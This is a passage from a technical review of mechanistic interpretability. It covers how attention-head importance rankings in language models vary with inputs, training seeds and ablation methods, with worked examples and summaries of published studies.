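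A negative result like this could also mean that the tests were too weak to find real differences. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring recall of a memorised pair. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different groups of components in six of the trained models, and the same search and tests then detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting a band-specific advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same overall result.

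The result also depends on testing exactly the connections that the search found. Many circuit studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in a circuit. Doing so raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because much of the accuracy came from the extra connections. Two circuits may therefore perform equally well in a test that keeps whole heads, but this doesn't establish whether the selected connections matter.

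### Different heads for different sentences

Changing a prompt's wording can have a more regular effect than changing the frequency of its words. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families that matched the sentence templates. A name mover could carry different internal signals in different templates while keeping the same general role. Averaging over templates, as most work on this task does, would hide such differences.

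Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a clearer case of different heads with a similar job. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then change them, for example "the peach is in Box 1" followed by "Put the watch into Box 1". When the prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", the model should name both objects. Using path patching, they searched CodeLlama-13B for the heads that help it name the object from the description, and separately for the heads that help it name the object put in later. They sorted the heads into four groups:

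| Group | What its heads do | Overlap between the two circuits |
|---|---|---|
| A | attend to the object and raise its logit | substantial |
| B | pass the object's position in the text to group A | substantial |
| C | look up the earlier mention of the box and pass the position to group B | minimal |
| D | link the object to its box | minimal |

Tang and colleagues then patched activations from one circuit into the other, one group of heads at a time, and checked whether both correct objects were still the two most likely answers. Group D did best, even though the two circuits share few of its heads. The two sets of heads therefore seem to have much the same function for different sentences.

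Both searches used the same prompts and differed only in which object they scored, so this is not an exchange of ranks between inputs. It is also weak evidence of redundancy, because the two sets of heads work at different places in the text and the test does not show that one set would take over if the other were missing. They may have similar functions without being able to replace each other. Even so, a ranking based on one object would leave out most of the heads that link the other object to its box.

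### Rankings that hold across inputs

In other experiments, rankings stayed much the same when the input changed. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked the 448 attention heads of the language model Qwen3-1.7B because they wanted to give most of them a form of attention that takes less computation, without harming the model's ability to find a fact in a long text. They scored each head by replacing its output with its output on a text containing a different fact, while holding all later attention outputs at their normal values. The ranking from scores averaged over only six samples had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from 32 samples. The 32 highest-ranked heads also stayed largely the same across text lengths, although exact ranks drifted at intermediate lengths.

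Tan and colleagues nevertheless warn that the ranks of individual heads are noisy even when the selected set is stable, and they attribute this to backup heads. The warning is sensible, but the explanation does not fit their scores very well. With later attention frozen, a backup head in a later layer cannot respond, so it cannot make these scores noisy. Near-ties are a more likely cause, since 407 of the 448 heads each accounted for less than 0.5% of the total effect. A correlation of 0.92 is also compatible with many exchanges. In the earlier calculation, two heads with means of 1.0 and 0.9 would still be in the wrong order about 28% of the time after averaging over six inputs.

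The model does need the heads at the top of this ranking. Removing the highest-ranked heads, about 1% of the total, made it fail on most of the retrieval questions, while removing the same number of random heads did little damage. Any backups therefore could not make up for the loss. Compensating was hard, though, because the replacement activations carried evidence for a wrong answer, as in the animacy experiment.

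Some heads keep a high rank even when the language of the prompt changes. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a verb form that agrees with its subject, such as "he speaks" instead of "he speak". They tested six models from five families on 29 languages. In each language they took pairs of prompts with different subjects, copied one head's output at a time from one prompt into the other, and measured how much this restored the right verb ending. They averaged each head's score over 50 prompts and compared the scores between languages.

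Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation between two languages' head scores was 0.59. This is notable agreement, since Michel and colleagues found a similar correlation when they changed only the kind of text. But the correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variance. The few heads with large scores also dominate the correlation. When Gidi and colleagues correlated ranks instead of scores, the results were noisier, which suggests that the leading heads recur more reliably than the full order. They averaged over prompts first, so their results don't rule out two leading heads exchanging places from one verb to the next.

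The heads that ranked among the top 20 in each of two languages also divided their attention in similar ways, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But two heads could score high without doing the same job, because the comparison used only three categories (the subject pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and about 69% of the attention went to everything else.

Scores can also change because two prompts require different grammatical operations. In English, for example, present-tense verbs change form only after subjects like "he" or "she". In all six models, the scores for English were more similar to those for other languages with verb agreement when the prompt required this change than when it did not. The heads that matter can therefore differ between two English prompts, and such a change in ranking would not be a sign of redundancy.

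## What decides which of several similar components dominates?

An attention head can dominate on one prompt but not on the next with the same weights, so dominance must depend partly on the input. It also depends on training, which sets those weights. Researchers can study the input's effect by keeping the weights fixed and changing the prompt or the activations. To study the effect of training, they have to train the network more than once or compare checkpoints from a single run.

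### Attention, write strength and scale

On a single prompt, a head's direct effect depends on where it attends, what it writes, and how the model rescales the result. For the indirect-object prompt we can write it as:

direct effect = (1/S) · Σ a(j) · r(j), summed over all positions j

Here a(j) is the attention that the head, at the end of the prompt, gives to position j, r(j) is how strongly the head would write towards "Mary" rather than "John" if all its attention went to j, and S is the final normalisation factor. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer layer in much the same way, with a head's attention and its output matrices as separate factors, but without the normalisation.

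As an illustration, take two name movers, set S to 1, and count only what they write when they attend to "Mary":

| | Attention to "Mary" | Write strength | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, first prompt | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Head B, first prompt | 0.50 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| Head A, second prompt | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Head B, second prompt | 0.50 | 2.2 | 1.10 |

A has the larger effect on the first prompt and B on the second, with the same weights. The two heads tie when A's attention to "Mary" is 0.55. Attention is a softmax over one score per position, so A loses its lead once its score for "Mary" drops by about 0.2 relative to the other positions. B leads by more if the attention A loses goes to "John", because A then also writes towards the wrong name. With 0.15 of its attention on "John" and the same write strength, A's effect would be 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

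Write strength can also change between prompts, because it depends on the residual stream at the position the head attends to. That stream varies with the name at that position and with what earlier layers have added. For example, a head might copy some names more strongly than others.

The normalisation factor S is the same for both heads on any one prompt, so it cannot change which head has the larger direct effect there, but it can change which has the larger average over a dataset. With S equal to 1 on both prompts, B has the higher average, 1.10 against 1.05. If S is 2.5 on the second prompt, the effects there shrink to 0.36 for A and 0.44 for B, and A has the higher average, 0.78 against 0.77. The order changes because prompts with a small S count for more in the average, and this weighting is unrelated to how either head works.

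### Why depth matters

A head's attention depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this for the indirect-object task in the Pythia models, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They removed the information that S-inhibition heads give the name movers about the repeated name's position, but kept the information about which name it was. The name movers then attended less to the correct name and more to the wrong one. They therefore measured one cause of the kind of change in the illustration. Removing the position information would swap two name movers' ranks only if one relied on it more than the other, which the researchers did not test.

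Similar heads can also affect each other, but only if one is in a later layer and can respond to the other, as the counterweights and copy-suppression heads do. Suppose that B is in a later layer than A and attends less to "Mary" when A has already copied the name:

B's attention = 0.62 − 0.1 × A's direct effect

On the first prompt, this leaves B's attention at 0.50. On the second, where A's effect is only 0.90, B's attention rises to 0.53 and its effect to 1.17. The drop in A's effect therefore increases B's, which widens the gap between them.

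Depth also affects the ablation scores. Removing A on the first prompt raises B's attention to 0.62 and its effect to 1.36, so the output falls by only 0.94. Removing B lowers the output by the full 1.10, because A comes earlier and its output doesn't change. B therefore ranks first by ablation, even though A has the larger direct effect on this prompt.

### The same heads under different instructions

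The wording of a task can change how heads affect one another even when the facts in the prompt stay the same. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models prompts stating whether each of the connections A→B, B→C and A→C was present in a three-point graph. They asked either whether the path from A through B to C existed or whether the direct connection from A to C existed. They used graphs for which the two questions have opposite answers.

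In each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they selected three attention heads at increasing depth, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They measured two things:

- Influence is how far a later site moves when an earlier head's output shifts along a direction that separates the two instructions. The unit at each site is one standard deviation of its normal variation in that direction.
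- Importance is how much the correct answer's lead falls under mean ablation of a site.

In the smallest model, changing the question altered H1's influence on all three later sites:

| H1's influence on | Path question | Direct-connection question |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| the later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

The influence on H3 more than doubled, and the influence on H2 almost disappeared. All the values are small, though. Shifting H1 by one standard deviation moved H3 by at most about 2% of a standard deviation.

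To compare influence with importance in four of the models, Mohapatra and Bassett treated each set of scores as a vector and measured the angle by which it turned between the two questions. Influence turned more than importance in all four, by 30 degrees more in Gemma-2-9B but less than 1 degree more in Falcon-H1-7B. But the residual-stream site accounted for 97.8% to 99.95% of the squared length of the importance vector, so the heads could hardly affect its direction. When the researchers left that site out, the pattern disappeared:

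| Model | Turn in influence, heads only | Turn in importance, heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.5° | 12.7° |

The difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero in any of the four models. Importance therefore changes less than influence across the full set of sites, but this result does not hold for the heads.

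The ranking can also change when the angle is small. If two heads with importance scores of 0.1 and 0.2 swap scores while the residual-stream site stays at 8, the vector turns by only 1 degree. The angle doesn't depend on the vector's overall size either. In Gemma, replacing the residual-stream site caused a drop of 8.0 logits under the path question and 3.3 under the other, yet the importance vector turned by only about 4 degrees.

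#### Changing the task without changing the prompt

A further experiment shows more directly that the model's internal state determines what a head responds to. Mohapatra and Bassett instructed Gemma and Qwen to report the first of three numbered facts, then added a fixed vector to the residual stream before layer 12. The vector was the average difference between activations under "read fact 2" and "read fact 1". Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and did the same when the instruction and the edit were reversed. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

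The heads also switched which fact they responded to. In Gemma, H2's squared response to a change in fact 1 fell from 81.6 to 8.4, while its response to a change in fact 2 rose from 6.5 to 83.5. The prompt and weights stayed the same, so the edited activations must have caused the switch. But undoing the change in H2 or H3 alone reversed less than 2% of the shift in the answer, so neither head by itself accounted for much of that shift.

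How much a head's output matters can also depend on the other facts. In versions of the two models with extra training on graph tasks, the researchers added the same vector to H2's output in two contexts and measured H3's response. The mean squared response was larger when the fact in question could affect the answer than when it could not, by a factor of 1.4 in Gemma and 1.5 in Qwen.

These experiments show that context changes heads' roles, but they don't test competition between similar heads. The three heads in each model are at different depths (layers 1, 26 and 32 in Gemma), and Mohapatra and Bassett chose them because they contribute to the answer, not because they do the same job.

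### How a small advantage can grow in training

Before training, the heads in a layer differ only in their random starting weights. Swapping all the weights of two heads leaves the network's output unchanged, so the architecture gives neither an advantage. A small difference in starting weights could be enough to make one head dominate if training amplifies it.

A simple calculation shows when that happens. Suppose that a head's effect is the product of several factors it has to learn together, such as how well it finds the right token and how strongly it copies it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each factor at a rate proportional to the product of the others, times the remaining error. Let all of head A's factors start at 0.11 and all of head B's at 0.10. When A's factors reach 1, the effects are:

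| Number of factors | Ratio of A's effect to B's at the start | A's effect at the end | B's effect at the end | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.14 | 7.0 |

With two factors, both heads grow by the same proportion, so A's relative lead stays the same. With three factors, A also grows faster in proportion to its size, so a 10% head start in each factor ends as a sevenfold difference in effect. If the two heads together remove the error at that point, training stops improving either of them, and B stays weak even though it could have learned the whole task. Real heads are more complicated because attention cannot exceed 1 and several heads may depend on the same earlier component.

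*Specialization of softmax attention heads*, discussed in the section on pruning, cites evidence that specialised heads emerge in distinct stages, often with a sharp change in the model's error. According to the theory in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), heads that start out nearly the same move together for a while. During this phase, attention and written output strengthen each other, so the feature of the data that leads at the start stays ahead. The size of the heads' initial difference determines how long they stay together. They may then diverge, but the theory does not predict which head will lead.

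#### A race between induction heads

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a direct test. It trained a two-layer transformer, with attention heads but no MLP blocks, on a matching task. The model saw two handwritten characters with random labels, then a third character that matched one of them, and had to give the matching character's label. The model solved the task with induction heads, which find the earlier match and copy what came after it.

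All eight heads in the second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads, and head 3 emerged first and became the strongest. Removing head 3 from the trained network lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other head made almost no difference. When only one second-layer head was kept, head 3 reached 98% accuracy, and several others also did well. The seven weaker heads together could make up for the loss of head 3, so the heads were clearly redundant. However, the ablation scores were low partly because accuracy was close to 100%, which leaves little room for a head's contribution to show.

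Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights once for each of the eight second-layer heads, keeping only that head active in the layer throughout training. Every head learned the task, but at different times and more slowly than the full network. Extra heads may therefore develop because they speed up learning, even if the finished network could do without them.

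Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and became the strongest head in the full network. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the error, so that the fastest one contributes the largest share of the reduction. The evidence for this conjecture is thin, because it comes from one network with eight heads, where the fastest head would also be the strongest by chance one time in eight. The order after head 3 does not fit a simple race, since head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of head 3 helped head 1 develop. If so, heads that can replace each other may also help each other learn.

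Musat and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the starting weights can decide the outcome, though in a simplified setting. They proved that training on a broad class of copying and matching tasks can be described by a small number of coordinates, each standing for one elementary operation in one head. If a model's starting weights have this form, they keep it throughout training. They then let several circuits that solve the same task compete within one transformer, and found that the starting weights determined which circuit won. Sharp boundaries separated the starting weights that led to different winners, so near a boundary a tiny difference changes the winner. It is less certain that an ordinary random start leads to the same simple dynamics, because Musat and colleagues support that part only with experiments.

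### Do the same heads lead after retraining?

If starting weights decide which head leads, training the same design from different starting weights should change which head leads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 kinds of small language model from different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights. They trained each model with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times, and each of two versions of GPT-2 small 5 times.

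Head numbers don't correspond across runs, so the comparison matches heads by their attention patterns. It pairs each head in one run with the head in the same layer of another run whose attention on 100 prompts was most similar. A head's stability is the average similarity of these best matches, and a value of 1 means that every run contains a head with an identical pattern.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The drop was larger in deeper models, and stability also decreased as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

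Middle-layer heads also differed most from the other heads in their own layer, which may explain part of the drop. When many heads in a layer have similar patterns, a good match is easy to find, and several heads can match the same one. High stability in an early layer may therefore reflect similarity among the heads within each run. The measure compares only attention patterns, so two heads with the same pattern could still produce different outputs.

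#### The importance of unstable heads

Bali and colleagues zero-ablated each head of one run and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within each layer, they calculated the correlation between a head's stability and the damage from removing it. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, and they conclude that unstable heads matter more in later layers. The individual correlations were small and noisy, and each was based on only 8 to 16 heads. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the most important late heads may be the hardest to find again in another run, which is a concern for anyone who wants to generalise from a ranking.

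#### The effect of weight decay

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, clearly affected how stable heads were. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, and it barely changed how well the models predicted text. The stability gains were small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks.

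Because the models were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the choice of optimiser affects stability. The reason is less certain, but Bali and colleagues suspect that overly large weights make heads unstable. Layers with larger query weights (which help determine which tokens a head attends to) tended to be less stable, and AdamW kept head outputs smaller. But the correlation between query weights and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 across the 8-layer models, and other effects of AdamW could also be responsible.

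The residual stream seemed more stable than the heads that write to it, which would explain why models with different heads behave alike. But Bali and colleagues measured similarity differently for the stream and the heads, so the values are not directly comparable.

#### A ranking that survived five seeds

A smaller study found much more agreement. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer to recognise which jets (sprays of particles from high-energy collisions) come from top quarks. The model has 16 heads in four layers, and they trained it from five random seeds. They zero-ablated each head and measured how much the model's lead for "top quark" fell. The same six heads ranked highest in all five runs, and only their order varied.

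The top two heads were almost tied, with average effects of 1.491 and 1.469 and standard deviations of about 0.05. Assuming no correlation, the second would outrank the first in about 38% of runs, by the earlier formula for near-ties. So we can be confident that both heads are near the top, but not about which is first.

Rai and Ganguly take the agreement as a first sign that the circuit reflects the task and the data, not the random start. But it would be surprising for the same numbered heads to lead in five independent runs. Two of the six heads are in the first layer, three in the second and one in the fourth. With four heads in each layer, there are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 ways to choose heads with that distribution, and independent starting weights should favour none of them. The result makes sense if matching heads received the same number in every run, or if the runs shared something that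 favoured particular heads. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence that the ranking would hold with a new random start.

### Heads that lose their role during training

The head that dominates early in training does not necessarily dominate later. Tigges and colleagues tracked the Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training, using copies saved at up to 154 points. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped behaving like one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which produces the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", weakened towards the end of training while another head took on the same behaviour. Larger models generally kept more of the same components, but one task's circuit changed considerably even late in training.

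Performance on the tasks stayed largely the same, and so did the steps of the indirect-object algorithm. At each stage, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads for each step again and measured how much of the relevant effect they explained as a group. The name movers and copy-suppression heads together explained more than 70% throughout, and the groups for the other steps generally explained more than 50%. The measure adds up whichever heads qualify at the time, so it would stay high even if every head in a group changed. It therefore supports stability at the level of groups but can't show whether the ranking within a group changed.

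Nobody has shown what causes these exchanges. Tigges and colleagues think that self-repair may help keep performance stable, but they leave the question to later work. A new head might displace the old one, or the old one might fade for another reason and leave an error that the new one learns to correct. To test this, researchers could use Singh and colleagues' method to resume training from a copy saved just before the exchange, with the new head switched off. The old head would then keep its role if the new one had displaced it, but would fade anyway if there was another cause.

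## Does the ranking depend on how importance is measured?

A ranking can also change while the network and the prompts stay the same, because it depends on what researchers replace a component's output with and which other components they leave in place. Either choice can reverse the order of two components.

### What each replacement value removes

As an illustration, suppose that two heads add to the logit difference and that nothing later in the network responds to them. Head A adds 4 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half. Head B adds 2 on half of them and −2 on the other half. The table gives the average squared change in the logit difference, since squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling:

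| Replacement value | Head A | Head B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 4 | A |
| Mean over the prompts | 1 | 4 | B |
| Output on a random prompt | 2 | 8 | B |

Head A's output consists of a constant offset of 3 and a part that varies by 1 in either direction. Only the varying part carries information about the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, so the average squared change is 3² + 1² = 10. Mean ablation keeps the offset and removes only the varying part, so the average squared change is 1. Resample ablation also keeps the offset, but it replaces the varying part with one from another prompt, which doubles the average squared change to 2. Zero ablation therefore measures how much the model's output depends on the head writing anything, mean ablation measures how much it depends on the head's information about this prompt, and resample ablation measures how much it changes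 when the head carries another prompt's information instead.

In this additive example, mean and resample ablation must rank the components in the same order, because one score is always twice the other. In a real network the rankings can differ, because later components respond to the replacement value. The mean may be a value that the component never takes, as with B, which always adds 2 or −2 but has a mean of 0. Zero can be even further from a component's normal values, as with the neuron for which zero ablation amounted to a dose of −2.

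### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can damage the model's output. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one or receives a conflicting mixture that never occurred in training.

In their example, a model has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the model only lost this information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from its normal output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the divergence is infinite.

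To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of D(x, a) over inputs x

optimal ablation score = average of D(x, a*) over inputs x

Here D(x, a) is the KL divergence between the normal output on x and the output with the component fixed at a. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower score. Zero and the mean are constants, and resampling picks a constant at random, so its average damage cannot be lower than the best constant's. Li and Janson argue that a score should reflect the best the model could do without the component. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from the replacement value, because the best constant also contains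 no information about the input.

They compared the methods on the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. Their reference was counterfactual replacement, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They consider it the best earlier way to measure the effect of deleting a component, since it changes little else, but it requires a suitable second sentence for every prompt.

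| Replacement value | Optimal score as a share of this score (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

The second column suggests that spoofing accounts for most of the damage under the usual methods. The correlations show that spoofing also affects the ranking, because it inflates some scores more than others, and that zero ablation produces a considerably different order from counterfactual replacement.

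The replacement value can also change how close a whole circuit seems to the best possible one. Li and Janson searched for sets of connections that perform the task with everything else ablated, and compared them with the circuit Wang and colleagues built by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best set they found of the same size did only 29% less damage than the hand-built circuit. Under the other methods they tried, even sets smaller than the hand-built circuit did 84% to 85% less damage than it did.

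Redundancy complicates the case for optimal ablation. Optimal ablation uses the replacement value that leaves the model performing best, and Li and Janson acknowledge that this value may activate mechanisms the model was not using before. For example, the best constant for a name mover might make the backup heads copy the name. They doubt that a model would have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity, but the backups in GPT-2 small are a reason for caution on the task they tested. A low optimal score is good evidence that the model can do without a component's information, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use that information on a normal run. The score also cannot be negative, because it measures distance from the normal output, so it doesn't distinguish a head that supports the right answer from one that opposes it.

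### Separating content from a constant offset

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare two replacements rather than looking for the best one. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, adapts the Sobol index, a statistical measure of the share of an output's variance that one input or interaction explains (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025). *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) defines the total Sobol index for the inputs of an image classifier. This index also includes every interaction that involves the input.

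Guo and colleagues apply the idea to a layer's attention heads as a group or to its MLP block. The swap takes the group's output from a donor prompt with a similar logit difference and similar direct effects in each layer. With Y as the normal logit difference, they calculate:

swap index = average of (Y − Y after the swap)² / (2 × variance of Y)

zero index = average of (Y − Y after zero ablation)² / (2 × variance of Y)

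contrast = swap index − zero index

The factor of 2 is there because the squared difference between two independent draws of Y is, on average, twice the variance of Y. If one group determined Y completely, replacing its output with an independent one would therefore give an index of 1. An index above 1 suggests that the intervention has pushed the model outside its normal range, and Guo and colleagues exclude such results.

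They interpret a positive contrast as a sign that the group carries content, and a negative one as a sign that the computation needs the group's output whatever the content. Their proof assumes that the output is a constant plus content that varies independently between matched prompts, and that the rest of the network responds almost linearly. If C is the average squared effect of the content and N that of the constant, then up to an approximation error:

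swap index = 2C / (2 × variance of Y)

zero index = (C + N) / (2 × variance of Y)

contrast = (C − N) / (2 × variance of Y)

In the earlier illustration, head A has C = 1 and N = 9, so its contrast is negative. Head B has C = 4 and N = 0, so its contrast is positive. Head A also carries content, and its negative contrast means only that its constant part has the larger effect.

#### The first MLP block of GPT-2 small

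Guo and colleagues tested the method on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". When they replaced the first MLP block's output at the final position with its output on the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th. Across 500 pairs of prompts, the block had a swap index of 0.181, the highest of the 24 groups, and a contrast of 0.103. The same block ranked 11th by direct effect, 9th by zero ablation and 13th by a gradient estimate.

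To find out what information the block carries, they chose donors that shared either the subject (such as "Yahoo! Tech") or the relation (such as "is owned by") with the original prompt. When both differed, the block's swap index was 0.214. Sharing the subject lowered it only to 0.172, but sharing the relation lowered it to 0.081, so the block mainly carries information about the relation. For the attention heads in layer 9, by contrast, sharing the subject lowered the index from 0.067 to 0.014. The result for the MLP block may not be surprising, because the last word of the prompt ("by" or "in") already indicates much about the relation. So early in the network, the stream at the final position contains little beyond that word and what one layer of heads has added.

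Other results in the paper make the separation look less clean than the formulas suggest:

- Under the proof's assumptions, the swap index can be at most twice the zero index, apart from approximation error. The ratio was 2.31 for this block and 5.37 for the first MLP block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first could be sampling error, but the second suggests that the swap also disrupts later layers in ways that the near-linear model leaves out, much like spoofing.
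- Random noise in place of a donor's output gave the GPT-2 block an index of 0.101, more than half of the effect of a real swap.
- Mean ablation also ranked the block first, so finding it did not require the new method. Guo and colleagues cite the positive difference between the swap and mean-ablation indices as support for their interpretation, but under their own assumptions that difference can never be negative.
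- The main comparison puts the block ninth under zero ablation, while a caption in the appendix implies that it came first. The two rankings may use different formulas, but until someone resolves the conflict, it is unclear how badly zero ablation underrates the block.

The difference between tasks is more convincing. On the indirect-object task, the first MLP block had a negative contrast, and the largest positive contrasts were in attention layers 9 and 10, which contain name movers and backups. A component's role by this measure therefore depends on the task, as Guo and colleagues stress.

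### Shapley values

All the scores so far remove one component from an otherwise intact network. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, also take into account what the component adds when others are missing. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the components in the set S work normally. For a network with n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ [V(S and i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of the same size as S), summed over all sets S that exclude i

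Equivalently, one can start with everything ablated, restore the components one at a time in random order, record how much performance rises when i is restored, and average that rise over all possible orders. If performance is 0 with everything ablated, the values add up to the performance of the full network.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify the formula by showing that it is the only way to divide the total that meets three conditions. A component that doesn't change the performance of any set it is added to must get 0. Two components that are interchangeable in every set must get the same value. If performance is the sum of two measures, each component's value must be the sum of its values under those measures.

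With only two components, there are two orders, and the formula becomes:

φ(A) = ½ · [V(A) − V(neither)] + ½ · [V(A and B) − V(B)]

The three redundancy cases below all have V(neither) = 0 and V(A and B) = 1:

| Case | V(A) | V(B) | Ablation effects of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
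| B is a backup for A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 and 0 | 0.65 and 0.35 |

If either component is enough to produce the output, A adds 1 when it is restored first and 0 when it is restored second, and if the output needs both, A adds 0 when restored first and 1 when restored second. Averaging hides this difference between redundancy and joint necessity, so researchers would lose less information by reporting the two terms in the formula separately. For two components, the Shapley value also equals the ablation effect plus half the interaction. It is therefore ½ both under redundancy, where the ablation effect is 0 and the interaction is +1, and under joint necessity, where the ablation effect is 1 and the interaction is −1.

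In the backup case, B adds 0.7 if it returns first and nothing if it returns second, so its value is the average, 0.35. A adds 1 if it returns first and 0.3 if it returns second, so its value is 0.65. B gets more than a third of the credit, although it was inactive on the normal run.

#### Is credit for an inactive backup a mistake?

Crediting B with 0.35 is a mistake if the ranking is supposed to describe how the network produced this output. B wrote nothing, and its credit depends entirely on what the network would have done without A, which was present. Halpern and Pearl's definition would exclude B as a cause for the same reason it excludes Billy's throw.

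But the Shapley value describes what each component can contribute across many damaged versions of the network, and B's ability to replace A is a real property of the network. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour or decide which components to prune needs to know about B, because ablating A alone would leave 70% of the output. The Shapley value is a reasonable measure of capability, but it is a mistake to read it as a record of activity.

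Sharing the credit among redundant components can still produce misleading ranks, because a component's rank then depends on how many others can perform the same function. Suppose that either A or B is enough for an output of 1, and that an independent component C adds a further 0.4. A and B each get 0.5 and rank above C, which gets 0.4. If the network had a third component equivalent to A and B, each of the three would get 1/3 and C would rank first, even though their shared function matters as much as before.

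#### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each counted as one neuron. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean. Li and Janson point out that this choice is separate from the choice to use Shapley values, which can be calculated with any replacement value.

Testing every set of filters would be impossible, so Ghorbani and Zou removed filters one after another in random orders and averaged the drops in accuracy. They stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. They also stopped each sequence once accuracy had collapsed and counted later drops as zero, so the values mainly reflect what filters add while the network still works reasonably well.

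Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. In tests on four image classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class did more damage to that class than removing those with the largest single-ablation effects. Shapley values are therefore useful for finding a damaging set of filters. But the test favours them because they already average over joint removals, so it does not show that they more accurately describe what each filter does.

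Ghorbani and Zou also trained a smaller network with and without dropout. With dropout, the filters' values were closer to zero and removing the top filters hurt performance less, which they attribute to greater redundancy. We would expect this if more filters shared the credit for each function. However, removing the top 30 filters still ruined the network's performance, so dropout did not make every filter replaceable.

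The ranking also depended on the performance measure. When Inception-v3's filters were scored by how much they helped an attacker fool the network with altered images, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy.

### Varying seven choices at once

Real studies combine many such decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven of them in searches for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation. The searches scored the model's 32,491 connections with gradient-based methods. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. A company might file this kind of statement under the EU's AI Act.

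The statements differed in 73.2% of all pairs of circuits. The last column shows how often they still differed when both circuits used the same option for one choice:

| Choice | Options | Statements that differ with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure for evaluating circuits | 4 | 59.4% |
| Replacement value | 7 | 70.1% |
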